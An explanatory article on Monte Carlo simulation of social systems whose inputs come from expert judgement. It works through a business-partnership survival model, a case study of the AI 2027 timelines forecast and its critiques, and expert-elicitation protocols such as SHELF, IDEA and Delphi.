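# Monte Carlo simulation of social and relational systems with inputs set by expert opinion

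## What a Monte Carlo simulation does

A Monte Carlo simulation estimates how an uncertain process may turn out. An analyst writes a model, a set of rules or equations that turn input numbers into an outcome. A computer then runs the model thousands of times, drawing the uncertain numbers or events at random each time. The results show which outcomes are common under the model and which are rare. Engineers use the method to study nuclear waste storage, regulators use it to study people's exposure to pollutants, and demographers use it to study births.

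A parameter is a number that the model takes as input, such as the yearly chance that two business partners have a serious dispute. When nobody knows its exact value, the analyst gives it an input distribution, which describes how probable each possible value is. The simplest is the uniform distribution, under which every value between a lower and an upper limit is equally likely. *Assigning probability distributions to input parameters of performance assessment models* (Mishra, 2002) treats it as a rough model for cases where only the limits are known. A run is one pass through the model with one set of values drawn from the input distributions. The outcome distribution is the spread of results over all runs. The analyst can use it to find, for example, the average result or the share of runs that end badly.

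The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam had the idea in 1946, while playing solitaire as he recovered from an illness. He recalled trying to calculate the chance of winning a game, then wondering whether it would be more practical to lay the cards out a hundred times and count the wins (Eckhardt, 1987). He discussed this with John von Neumann, who in March 1947 drew up a plan for applying it to neutrons in a nuclear weapon. *Los Alamos Bets on ENIAC* (Haigh, Priestley and Rope, 2014) reconstructs the first computerised version, which ran on ENIAC, an early electronic computer, in the spring of 1948. The name came from Nicholas Metropolis, a colleague of Ulam and von Neumann. *The Beginning of the Monte Carlo Method* (Metropolis, 1987) links it to an uncle of Ulam's who borrowed money from relatives because he "just had to go to Monte Carlo".

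In the neutron problem, the computer followed one neutron at a time. It randomly drew the distance to the next collision and then the outcome of that collision. The neutron could bounce off a nucleus, be absorbed by it or split it, and a split released new neutrons that the computer followed in the same way. To choose among outcomes, a simulation divides the interval from 0 to 1 into segments whose lengths equal the outcomes' probabilities, then draws a random number and picks the outcome whose segment contains it. This method assumes that the probabilities are known. Metropolis and Ulam (1949) described their games of chance under this assumption in *The Monte Carlo Method*, and it was reasonable for neutrons because physicists had data on how neutrons behave in each material.

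### Why social systems lack measured inputs

A system is social when its outcome depends on what people do to and with each other. It is relational when the outcome depends on particular ties, as in a couple, a team, an alliance or a network of suppliers. Analysts of these systems often have no data comparable to the physicists' data.

One reason is that people react to one another. A partner who has apologised twice and got no answer may not apologise a third time, so the chance of repairing the next quarrel depends on how the last one went. Conditions also change, so a record of disputes from before the birth of a child, or before a firm lost its main customer, describes a situation that no longer exists. Comparable cases are also few. Suppose two partners have had two serious disputes and repaired both. If their true chance of repairing a dispute were 0.9, they would repair both 81% of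 the time. If it were 0.5, they would still repair both 25% of the time. Two disputes are far too few to tell a strong partnership from a weak one, and twenty more may take decades.

Models trained on large datasets can still predict social outcomes poorly. Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset Poorly Predict Hundreds*, used survey data on American children and their families from birth to age 9 to try to predict 484 outcomes at age 15, training up to 15,160 models for each. On their scale, 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than guessing the average for everybody. The median score was 0.03. For outcomes concerning other people in the family's life, such as friends, romantic partners and neighbours, the median was 0.00. The highest score, 0.63, was for a relational outcome, whether the child's caregiver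 was married to the other biological parent. Much of that score probably reflects the fact that most marriages persist from one survey to the next.

These scores are for individual families. A survey can still give a sound average for a large group, but an analyst who needs the chance that a particular couple will break up cannot simply use that average. Low scores also don't prove that the outcomes are unpredictable. *On the Unknowable Limits to Prediction* (2024) argues that predictability always depends on the information available, and somebody who knew the family well might do better than the survey.

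Asking an expert for an input changes what the word "probability" means. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Guiding Principles for Monte Carlo Analysis* (1997) distinguishes the frequency of an event in a long series of identical trials from a person's degree of belief that it will occur, given what that person knows. When directly representative data are missing, which EPA considers normal in its own field, inference is inherently subjective. An expert's distribution for a parameter is a statement of belief, but the computer processes it exactly as it would a measured frequency.

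### A partnership that may break up

Take two people who run a business together; a marriage or an alliance would do as well. Each year a serious dispute occurs with chance d. The partners repair it with chance r, and an unrepaired dispute ends the partnership. For a given year to end it, a dispute must occur and the repair must fail, which has the chance d(1 − r). The partnership therefore gets through a year with chance 1 − d(1 − r). To last five years it must do so five times running, so its chance of surviving five years is

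S = (1 − d(1 − r))^5

With d = 0.30 and r = 0.70, S can be calculated without random draws. The yearly chance of ending is 0.30 × (1 − 0.70) = 0.09, so S is 0.91⁵, or 62.4%.

Now suppose an expert on such partnerships will not commit to 0.30 and 0.70, and says only that d lies between 0.1 and 0.5 and r between 0.4 and 1.0. The analyst gives each a uniform distribution over its range and draws the two independently, so the value drawn for d does not affect the value drawn for r. The analyst chose the uniform distributions and the independence without guidance from the expert. These two choices and the expert's ranges are the example's starting assumptions.

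For each run the computer produces two random numbers between 0 and 1 and stretches them to fit the ranges. If the first number is 0.25, d lies a quarter of the way from 0.1 to 0.5, at 0.20. If the second is 0.80, r lies four fifths of the way from 0.4 to 1.0, at 0.88. The yearly chance of ending is then 0.20 × 0.12 = 0.024, and S is 0.976 to the fifth power, or 88.6%. Two more runs go the same way:

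| Run | Random numbers | d | r | Yearly chance of ending | Five-year survival S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 and 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.88 | 0.024 | 88.6% |
| 2 | 0.90 and 0.15 | 0.46 | 0.49 | 0.235 | 26.3% |
| 3 | 0.55 and 0.45 | 0.32 | 0.67 | 0.106 | 57.2% |

The three results average 57.4%, but another three could easily average 75%. With many thousands of runs, the sampling error becomes small and the average settles near the mean survival of 65.5%. For a model this simple, calculus also gives that mean exactly. Individual runs can range from 16.8%, when d is 0.5 and r is 0.4, to 100%, when r is 1.

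The mean is about three points above the earlier 62.4%, even though the middles of the two ranges are still 0.30 and 0.70 and the yearly chance of ending still averages 0.09. The difference arises because five-year survival is the yearly chance of surviving raised to the fifth power. Lowering the yearly chance of ending from 0.09 to 0.03 raises survival from 62.4% to 85.9%, a gain of 23.5 points, while raising it by the same amount, to 0.15, cuts survival to 44.4%, a loss of only 18.0 points. Spreading the draws out therefore raises the average. The extra three points come entirely from the width of the expert's ranges and are not new evidence that the partnership will last. In general, putting average inputs into a model does not produce the average outcome unless the model is linear or close to it.

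The average also doesn't show how many draws have poor odds. The chance of surviving five years is below one half in 25.7% of draws. These are the draws in which the yearly chance of ending exceeds about 0.129, as it does in run 2 of the table but not in run 3. This share is the benchmark for the example, and how far it moves when an assumption changes shows how much that assumption mattered. It is the probability, given the starting assumptions, that the partnership has worse than even odds of lasting five years. The chance that the partnership ends within five years is a different figure, 34.5%, which is the complement of the 65.5% mean.

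### Chance, ignorance and a wrong model

Even if the expert knew that d was exactly 0.30 and r exactly 0.70, chance variation would make it impossible to say whether a particular partnership would last. About 624 of a thousand partnerships with those values would survive five years, but the model gives no way to tell beforehand which ones. A simulation can play out a partnership year by year, much as von Neumann's plan followed neutrons. In year one the computer draws 0.62, which is above 0.30, so there is no dispute. In year two it draws 0.11, so there is a dispute, and then 0.35, which is below 0.70, so the partners repair it. In year three it draws 0.24, so there is another dispute, and then 0.91, which is above 0.70, so the partnership ends. The formula for S already averages over all such histories, so the runs in the table needed only two random numbers each.

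Researchers have estimated how much chance matters for one real outcome that depends on couples, having a child. Sivak, Cantrell and colleagues (2026), in *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data*, report a contest in which 147 researchers tried to predict which Dutch residents would have a child within three years. The best model built on survey data identified 66% of those who did. The organisers then simulated a population in which births depended only on age, partnership, intentions and chance, which affected conception, pregnancy loss and contraceptive failure. A model with full information on the first three factors identified between 83% and 99% of the simulated parents, depending on how many births the organisers attributed to failed contraception. Chance therefore prevents even a fully informed model from predicting every birth, but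 it doesn't explain a good part of the real shortfall. Some of the rest may be due to data the contestants lacked, such as data on social interactions.

Parameter uncertainty is ignorance of the true d and r. It produces the whole spread from 16.8% to 100% in the partnership example, since every run in the table gives a chance of survival, not an actual outcome. Evidence could narrow the spread, and if the expert found records good enough to establish both values, only a single number would remain. The partnership's survival would still be as much a matter of chance as before. The same draws could instead describe a large population of partnerships that differ in d and r. In that case 25.7% would be the share of fragile partnerships, and further study would not reduce it. EPA calls such real differences variability and wants analysts to keep them separate from lack of knowledge wherever possible.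 The arithmetic is identical, so a reader can tell which of the two the distribution represents only if the analyst says so.

The modeller partly decides where chance ends and ignorance begins. *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026) calls this boundary a decision about where to stop refining, "not a property of the world". The partnership model treats a dispute in year three as chance, but a friend who knew that one partner had been hiding debts would have expected it. Sivak and colleagues acknowledge that genetics or environmental exposure might explain some of what their own simulation treated as luck. They also left out chance events in health, work and the forming of partnerships, so their estimate may be too high or too low.

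Structural uncertainty is doubt about whether the equation itself is right. In the formula for S, d and r are the same every year, a repaired dispute has no lasting effect, and only a dispute can end the partnership. Suppose there is also a 2% chance each year that one partner leaves for an unrelated reason, such as illness. With d = 0.30 and r = 0.70, five-year survival then drops from 62.4% to 56.4%. Drawing more values of d and r from the original model would not reveal the omission, because the equation has no term for such departures. *The use of mathematical modeling studies for evidence synthesis and guideline development*, a glossary of modelling terms, recommends examining structural uncertainty by building models with different structures and comparing their results. This comparison can cover only the alternatives that somebody has thought of.

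## Writing the model before any number is sampled

An analyst writing the partnership model from scratch would first define an outcome that somebody could check later, such as "Both partners still draw an income from the business five years from today." "Will the partnership last?" is too vague, because two partners may stop speaking but keep the firm registered for tax reasons, and readers would disagree about whether that counts as lasting.

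The causal steps come next, preferably as a diagram. In this model, a dispute arises, the partners try to repair it, and a failed repair ends the partnership. When the modeler writes these steps as equations, it is easy to assume something without noticing. The formula for S, for example, uses the same d and r every year. But suppose every repaired dispute leaves some resentment, which lowers the chance of repairing the next one by ten percentage points. With d at 0.30 and r starting at 0.70, five-year survival is then 58.0% instead of 62.4%.

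The analyst also decides which quantities vary from run to run and which stay fixed. Fixing a quantity amounts to claiming that its value is known or hardly matters, so each fixed value needs a reason. Finally, the analyst writes down what the model leaves out, such as illness, an offer from a buyer or the arrival of a third partner.

All this has to happen before sampling, because drawing more samples won't reveal a mistake in the model. If the partnership also faced the 2% yearly chance of an unrelated departure, the benchmark share of draws with poor odds would be 32.5%, not 25.7%. Ten runs of the original model might give 20% or 40%, and a million would give almost exactly 25.7%, because extra runs don't correct for the missing risk.

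### A curve that reaches infinity

This kind of problem arose publicly with a widely read forecast of AI progress, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025). *AI 2027* tells a detailed story in which AI goes from automating all coding to far surpassing human abilities during 2027. The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind it, published the story in April 2025 with several supplements. One was a Monte Carlo forecast of a single step, the arrival of a "superhuman coder", defined as an AI system that can do any coding task the best engineer at the leading AI company does, while being much faster and cheaper. The date depends on what companies and researchers do, and the forecasters had to estimate most of the inputs themselves.

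The simpler of the two methods used measurements by METR, a research group that tests AI systems. METR rates a task by how long it takes a human expert. An AI system with an 80% time horizon of one hour succeeds 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert an hour. METR found that horizons doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, with signs of a faster pace at the end.

The forecasters started from a horizon of 15 minutes and extended the trend until it reached a threshold they thought a superhuman coder would need. They added some months for the system to become cheap enough, then shortened the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research. Eli Lifland, one of the two main forecasters, put the threshold at ten years, and the other put it at a month and a half. Each run drew inputs such as the threshold and the first doubling time from lognormal distributions, which have a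 long tail of high values. The central estimate for the first doubling time was 4.5 months, with an 80% range from 2.5 to 9.

Each run also drew a shape for the curve. The forecasters gave a 45% chance to "superexponential" growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes a time T, the second takes 0.9T, the third 0.81T, and so on. The time needed for n doublings is therefore

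T(1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + … + 0.9^(n−1)) = T(1 − 0.9^n) / 0.1

As n grows, 0.9^n shrinks towards zero and the total approaches T/0.1, or ten times the first doubling time. Infinitely many doublings fit into that period, so if T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite 45 months after April 2025, in January 2029. The table follows the curve to that date. It assumes a working year of 2,000 hours and leaves out the allowance for faster research.

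| Doublings | Months elapsed | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 15 minutes |
| 10 | 29.3 | 256 hours |
| 20 | 39.5 | 131 working years |
| 30 | 43.1 | 134,000 working years |

Solving for the horizon H after a time t, with H₀ as the starting horizon, gives

H = H₀ / (1 − 0.1t/T)^6.58

The exponent is the logarithm of 2 divided by minus the logarithm of 0.9. The horizon becomes infinite when the bracket reaches zero, at t = 10T. H₀ does not appear in the bracket, so it does not affect that date.

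### What a reader of the code found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique, after working through the code and corresponding with the forecasters. Titotal first objected to the inputs that were held fixed. The simulation drew many inputs at random but set the starting horizon at 15 minutes in every run, although METR's own estimates had visible error bars. It also fixed the 10% reduction, one of the most influential numbers in the model, without explanation in the write-up.

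A Reddit user had already tried starting the simulation from 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. The formula shows why such an absurd change had so little effect on the superexponential runs. Reaching a threshold of ten working years takes about 37 months from a horizon of 15 minutes and about 45 months from 15 nanoseconds, so a starting point 60 billion times lower adds eight months. If every doubling took 4.5 months, it would add more than 13 years. The model's answer therefore comes from T and the 10%, and hardly depends on the ability of present-day AI.

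titotal then fitted two curves to METR's eleven data points. One was a superexponential curve of the same type, with the reduction at 8.4%, and the other was a gentler accelerating curve. Each had three adjustable numbers, and the difference in fit was negligible. By 2030 the first predicted an infinite horizon and the second a horizon of a few months. To press the point, titotal drew six curves in all, each with a plausible story about which data to trust. They put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to ten years away, or never. No amount of sampling within one of these curves would have told the forecasters about the other five.

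The second method, which the forecasters preferred, began with the date when AI would match the best human on RE-Bench, METR's set of research engineering tasks. The write-up showed an S-shaped curve fitted to past scores, which gave an 80% range for that date from early 2026 to early 2027. But the simulation code did not include this calculation. The forecasters had entered the dates themselves, with Lifland using September 2025 to January 2031 and the other forecaster using August 2025 to November 2026. Lifland said that the curve had informed these judgements. Even if it did, a reader of the write-up would have thought the date was calculated from data rather than set by expert opinion.

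titotal had mistakes to correct too. The critique at first said that the write-up left this input out altogether, and called that a falsehood. The input was in a table, so titotal apologised and withdrew the word, while maintaining that the text gave the wrong impression. titotal also withdrew a remark that an AI able to do thousand-year tasks would be superintelligent, because some existing software already embodies a thousand person-years of work. A further note conceded that following the median inputs, as the critique mostly did, only approximates what the full simulation does.

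When run backwards, the model implied that AI research was going about 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, but one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools sped up algorithmic progress by only 3% to 30%. In the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* (December 2025), the forecasters traced the mismatch largely to a bug in the code. Fixing it moved the median arrival date back by nine months. It also brought the superexponential curve much closer to past data and the exponential one further away, which they attributed to luck because they had not run this check before publishing.

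### An explicit model against an unstated one

The forecasters paid titotal $500 and conceded other problems besides the bug. They dropped an argument for superexponential growth that titotal had shown counted against it. They agreed that a graph they had circulated did not show the model's typical output, and that the RE-Bench step connected poorly to the rest of the model. Lifland's revised version treated the 10% as uncertain. Together, the corrections, including some prompted by a second critic, moved Lifland's median under the simpler method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

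The AI Futures Project kept the superexponential curve and came to think it deserved more than its original 45% weight. METR measures tasks by human working time, so an AI that beat people at tasks of every length would have an infinite horizon. If AI can reach that point with a finite amount of computing, growth must at some stage be faster than exponential. titotal had asked what would drive such growth. On the central estimates, the horizon goes from a thousand working years to ten thousand in about five weeks, which is too short a time for computing power, data or staff to change much.

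The argument from infinite horizons reasonably supports a curve that eventually bends upwards. But it doesn't establish when the bend begins or how sharp it is, and the date depends on both. The forecasters themselves called their choice of function fairly arbitrary.

Their broader defence was that "vibes+modeling is better than just vibes alone". Someone who enrols in law school without estimating when AI will transform legal work still implicitly assumes that the change is far off. titotal advised plans that are robust to extreme uncertainty. The forecasters agreed, but said such plans are hard to make without some probabilities. Someone who spread the arrival date evenly over a thousand years would have reason to plan very differently from someone who took seriously the short timelines common inside AI companies.

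Others also saw value in the exercise. *The practical value of flawed models* defends it, even though its author had set the probability of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code. In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz observed that people attract criticism this thorough by posting a wrong answer at length.

The nine-month bug is the best evidence for the defence, because people can find and fix such an error in a written model but not in an intuition. Still, a model that is open to correction can be wrong, and a simulation can make a guess look like a measurement. Lifland accepted that the write-up did not say prominently how much it relied on intuitive inputs, and admitted hesitating over a disclaimer for fear that some readers would dismiss the forecast entirely. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added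 a note to the story explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

### The replacement and its updates

In December 2025 the group replaced its entire earlier model with the AI Futures Model, which has three stages. The first ends with an automated coder, an AI good enough that the leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with a superhuman AI researcher, which makes human researchers unnecessary as well. The third covers AI systems improving themselves.

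The new model put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old one had. Most of the shift came from a better account of how AI speeds up AI research before coding is fully automated, and the group said that changes to the model had moved its views more than new data had. Lifland then used judgement to move the date from the model's late 2030 to mid-2032, mainly to allow for undiscovered errors. A similar adjustment had seemed to help with the old model.

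In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder then moved earlier, from late 2029 to mid-2028. Meanwhile, the measurements the model depended on were becoming less informative. Ajeya Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) reported that a new system had a time horizon of about 12 hours at 50% success, with a 95% range from 5.3 to 66 hours. AI systems were succeeding at nearly all of METR's tasks, which left too few hard ones to distinguish between strong systems.

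In August 2026 the forecasters stopped giving time horizons the most weight. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) wrote that it was unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. They preferred to extrapolate coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. In the simplest version, the extra speed (uplift minus one) doubles at a constant interval. Kokotajlo put current uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an automated coder at 20. The extra speed must then grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or about 21 months, and gives a date in spring 2028. With a starting uplift of 1.04, which Kokotajlo considers something like a lower bound, the date is spring 2030. In this version the date depends on the starting level of AI, as one would expect, and uplift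 does not become infinite at a finite date.

The August update also fixed two problems in how the forecast was set up. Earlier versions had left out the time needed to retrain AI systems after each improvement in method, and including it made very fast progress less likely. The forecasters also found that they had not agreed on what they were forecasting. Their published material implied that the dates allowed for slowdowns such as government intervention, but some of them had assumed there would be none. They decided to forecast what happens if development goes as fast as is technically feasible.

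Three methods, using time horizons, uplift and company revenue, produced nearly the same date, which gave Kokotajlo some confidence. This agreement deserves less weight than it seems to, because one person chose the inputs to all three. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the forecasters may have leaned subconsciously towards their existing views.

### Comparing the forecasts with events

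AI progress was at first slower than *AI 2027* predicted. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, put it at about 65% of the predicted pace, and the August update put it at 70% to 90%. In November, METR published an investigation of progress at the AI company Anthropic. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises it as finding that AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and that AI itself probably accounted for most of the acceleration.

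Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI had sped up progress by a factor of 1.7, which put this measure five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a factor that high by November had been under 4% in even the most aggressive version of their own model. Although events with a 4% chance sometimes happen, the forecasters took this one as a sign that the model was wrong and looked for the reason, without reaching a firm conclusion.

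Kokotajlo and his fellow forecasters now all think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development. In August Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%. One of their methods kept only the runs of the existing model that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median of February 2027. The date moved later when the runs also had to match a lower estimate for May 2026. Simpler extrapolations gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Filtering is a sensible way to learn about parameters, but every remaining run still uses the equations that made METR's estimate look so unlikely, so the simpler extrapolations are a useful check on the February date.

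In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) puts the chance of such a researcher in 2027 somewhat below one half, and warns that small differences in acceleration can shift the date dramatically. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, Karthik Tadepalli (2026) objects to a later step in the forecast. The forecasters also see a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028, and they model this as one more milestone of AI research. Sceptics think that progress outside AI research may have to wait for data from those fields. METR's report deals only with AI research, so it gives no evidence for either side. Tadepalli's point seems correct, and it makes the forecast for AI research much better supported than the one for white-collar work.

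Whether the original curve was too fast or too slow also depends on the tasks one measures. Ramez Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared it with data on how AI performs on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the curve's horizons were 111 and 114 times as long as those observed at the two companies. But Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* estimates that on software tasks with easily checked results, horizons at 50% success are about 20 times longer than on METR's own tasks. Like the question of whether the partnership will last, a forecast of "the time horizon" has no single right answer unless it names the tasks.

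People outside the group already use the model to judge policies. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new frontier model in their own research. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) ran that proposal through the group's latest model. The 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by about four months, because in the model research continues during the wait with the previous system, which is only slightly behind. A different set of equations could change how far behind the previous system is.

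## Turning expert opinion into probability distributions

In the partnership example, the expert gave two ranges and the analyst supplied the rest. Expert elicitation is a planned procedure for getting more of the distribution from people who know the subject and less from the analyst's habits.

### An elicitation from start to finish

In July 2014 the statistician Anthony O'Hagan ran a one-day workshop for the UK Department of Health, which wanted to know how common long-term illnesses such as diabetes would be among people aged 85 and over in 2035. He uses the workshop in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (O'Hagan, 2019) to explain the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), which he helped develop.

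The organisers chose five experts, among them an epidemiologist, a health policy analyst and a director of public health. O'Hagan recommends four to eight people who will listen to one another, and nobody who would naturally defer to another member. Hanea, Hemming and Nane (2021), in *Uncertainty Quantification with Experts*, report that neither credentials nor peer recommendations are associated with better judgements about uncertain facts, and they advise choosing people with varied backgrounds. For a business partnership, a panel of a mediator, a small-business accountant and a former partner in a failed business would probably be more useful than three mediators.

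The next step is to define each quantity. The workshop asked for the percentage change in the rate of illness per thousand people, rather than the number of illnesses in 2035, because good data already existed on the 2012 rate and the future population. Everybody had to agree on the wording, and the quantity had to have a true value that somebody could in principle find out.

The dispute chance d fails that last test as it stands. Whether or not a particular pair of partners has a serious dispute next year, the outcome won't reveal whether the chance was 0.2 or 0.4. Hanea and colleagues suggest asking for a frequency where one makes sense. An analyst could ask, "Of 100 two-owner firms like this one, how many will have a dispute in the next twelve months that stops the owners working together for a week?" That number exists, so a range for it has a clear meaning. For the probability of a single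 event, Hanea and colleagues would still ask for a low and a high value, to make the expert think harder, but would put only the best guess into the model. By that standard, the range from 0.1 to 0.5 for d is legitimate only if d is a frequency among similar partnerships. The expert then has to judge which partnerships are similar.

The experts also need evidence. SHELF organisers send them a dossier before the workshop and invite additions, because people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily. Hemming, Burgman and colleagues (2018), in *A Practical Guide to Structured Expert Elicitation using the IDEA Protocol*, prefer to withhold background figures until the experts have made their first estimates, because they worry about anchoring, the tendency to stay too close to a number one has just seen. O'Hagan demonstrated anchoring by asking about 180 people taking his courses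 how likely it was that more than 8 million Muslims lived in England and Wales in 2011, and how likely it was that more than 2 million did. Those asked about 8 million first gave higher probabilities, on average, to both. Hanea and colleagues know of no well-powered experiment comparing the protocols, so an organiser has to guess which bias will do more harm.

Experts also need practice. When the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) first ran an elicitation by email, the answers showed that experts had not read or had not understood the instructions.

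Each expert first privately writes down the lowest and highest plausible values, then imagines hearing that the truth lies just outside that range. An expert who would believe such a report should widen the range. The expert then gives the median, which the truth is equally likely to exceed or fall short of, and after that the quartiles, which split each half into two equally likely parts. Other protocols ask for the 5th and 95th percentiles, where the truth has a 5% chance of lying below the first and a 5% chance of lying above the second. O'Hagan distrusts these percentiles. He asked people to allow time for a taxi ride to Heathrow, and the first limit they gave averaged about 90 minutes whether he had asked for 95% confidence or for being "almost sure". The sample was small, but the result suggests that people interpret both phrases as "very likely".

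The experts then explain their answers, see everyone's distributions side by side, argue and revise. A facilitator runs the discussion, and someone records it without naming who said what. In O'Hagan's own record, the group put the chance of a rise above 4% at 0.2, although only one of the five experts had privately put it below 0.25. O'Hagan questioned this and the experts had reasons, but the record omits them, and he accepts that readers will rightly wonder about the figure.

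Many models give far less detail about how they obtained expert opinion. *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols for Healthcare Decision* (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024) cites a review of 25 company submissions to NICE, which assesses treatments for Britain's health service. Experts had informed 173 parameters across 23 of the submissions, but only four appraisals gave specific details of the method.

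### From percentiles to a curve

A simulation needs a probability for every possible value, but the expert has supplied only three or four points. If an expert gives d a median of 0.20 and quartiles of 0.15 and 0.30, a quarter of the probability lies in each of four ranges: below 0.15, 0.15 to 0.20, 0.20 to 0.30, and above 0.30.

One way to fill the gaps is to spread each quarter of the probability evenly, which gives a curve made of flat steps. *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, an appendix on the methods of the mathematician Roger Cooke, justifies this curve as the one that adds the least information to the stated percentiles, relative to a flat background. The analyst must still choose where the outer steps end. If they end at 0.05 and 0.70, half of the top quarter lies above 0.5, so the chance that d exceeds 0.5 is 12.5%.

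The other way is to fit a smooth curve from a chosen family as closely as possible to the expert's points. One such family is the lognormal, in which the logarithm of the quantity follows a bell curve. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it usually cannot match all three points. A lognormal that matches both quartiles here has its median at √(0.15 × 0.30) = 0.212, slightly above the expert's 0.20. It puts the chance that d exceeds 0.5 at 4.8%, well under half the figure from the steps. It also gives a chance of about 0.13% that d exceeds 1, which is impossible because d is a probability.

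The expert didn't say how the top quarter of the probability should be spread, so the difference between 12.5% and 4.8% comes entirely from the analyst's choice of curve. The analyst can fix this by showing the expert what the curve implies and asking whether it is acceptable. In the 2014 workshop, O'Hagan first tried a symmetrical curve but dropped it because the group's judgements were lopsided. He replaced it with a lognormal shifted to start at −2%, which ruled out any fall in the illness rate of more than 2%. He pointed this out, and the experts accepted this limit.

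### Lowest, most likely and highest

Plenty of simulations start from just three numbers, the lowest, most likely and highest values. Emmett and Goldman (2010), in *Identification of logical errors through Monte Carlo simulation*, writing for a company that sold simulation software, suggest a simple shape such as the triangular distribution when there are no historical data. Its probability rises in a straight line from the lowest value to the most likely one, then falls in a straight line to the highest. Its mean is the plain average of the three numbers. The PERT distribution is a smooth hump over the same range, and its mean counts the most likely value four times:

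(lowest + 4 × most likely + highest) / 6

Suppose an expert gives d a minimum of 0.1, a most likely value of 0.2 and a maximum of 0.9. The triangular distribution with these values has a mean of 0.40, and the PERT distribution has a mean of 0.30. The table compares both with a uniform distribution over the same range, keeping the repair chance r at 0.70.

| Distribution of d | Mean of d | Chance that d exceeds 0.5 | Mean five-year survival |
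|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.50 | 50.0% | 47.3% |
| Triangular | 0.40 | 28.6% | 54.7% |
| PERT | 0.30 | 8.8% | 63.5% |

The choice of shape moves survival by 16 points without any new information about the partnership. The uniform distribution ignores the expert's most likely value. The triangular distribution keeps it, but its straight sides put most of the probability above 0.2, leaving only a 12.5% chance that d is below it. That would surprise an expert who meant 0.2 as an even bet. The misunderstanding is easy to make because Hemming and colleagues' question format leaves open whether the "best guess" is a mean, a median or a mode (the most likely value). PERT pulls the distribution back towards 0.2, but the four in its formula is a convention and doesn't come from the expert.

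All three shapes also have hard limits at the expert's lowest and highest values. The simulation will never draw a value above 0.9, even if the expert meant 0.9 as a value that would be surprising but possible.

PERT is a special case of the beta distribution, stretched to fit the stated range. An ordinary beta distribution runs from 0 to 1, so it suits a probability, and two numbers set its shape. If they are 3 and 7, the mean is 0.30 and the standard deviation (roughly, the typical distance from the mean) is 0.14. If they are 30 and 70, the mean is the same but the standard deviation is 0.05. Both distributions fit an expert's best guess of 0.30, so an analyst who has only that guess and picks one of them is deciding how uncertain the expert is.

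The lognormal is symmetric in ratios around its median, so the true value is as likely to be more than double the median as less than half of it. That can be reasonable for a cost or a waiting time. For a probability such as d, the distribution needs a cap at 1, and an expert needs to approve its long upper tail as well as the rest of the curve.

### What four protocols do with disagreement

Several experts give several distributions for the same input, but a simulation usually needs one. The main protocols differ most in how they get from several to one.

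In the Delphi method, experts answer separately, see an anonymous summary of everyone's answers, and answer again. In the classic version the rounds continue until the group converges, but according to Soares and colleagues there is no agreed definition of consensus, and definitions range from 51% to 80% agreement. EFSA's version stops after a fixed number of rounds and averages the answers if they still differ. In one application, three melanoma specialists estimated how many patients with an advanced form of the disease would develop further tumours. They answered twice, reading each other's anonymous reasons in between, and the researchers averaged the second set of distributions.

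IDEA (Investigate, Discuss, Estimate, Aggregate) also has two rounds of private estimates, with a discussion between them. Experts use the discussion to clear up misread questions and bring out evidence, and they don't have to agree. Hanea and colleagues find that experts mostly keep their first answers unless they hear a good reason to change them.

In SHELF, the group must agree on a single distribution. The facilitator asks what a rational impartial observer would believe after hearing the whole discussion, so an expert can accept the answer without giving up a personal view. O'Hagan says that in his experience experts have never failed to agree on one. This is good evidence that the method is workable but weaker evidence that the agreed distributions are right, because people also agree when they are tired or outranked. O'Hagan tells facilitators to be suspicious when the group's distribution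 is narrower than the experts' private answers would suggest and nothing in the discussion explains why.

In Cooke's classical model, experts answer some extra questions to which the analyst knows the answers, and those who do well count for more when the experts' opinions are averaged. The experts need not meet, and the model isn't designed to reduce disagreement among them.

| Protocol | Contact between experts | How one distribution emerges |
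|---|---|---|
| Delphi (EFSA version) | Anonymous feedback between rounds | Average of the final answers |
| IDEA | Discussion between two private rounds | Average, with equal or unequal weights |
| SHELF | Discussion after one private round | Group agrees on an impartial observer's view |
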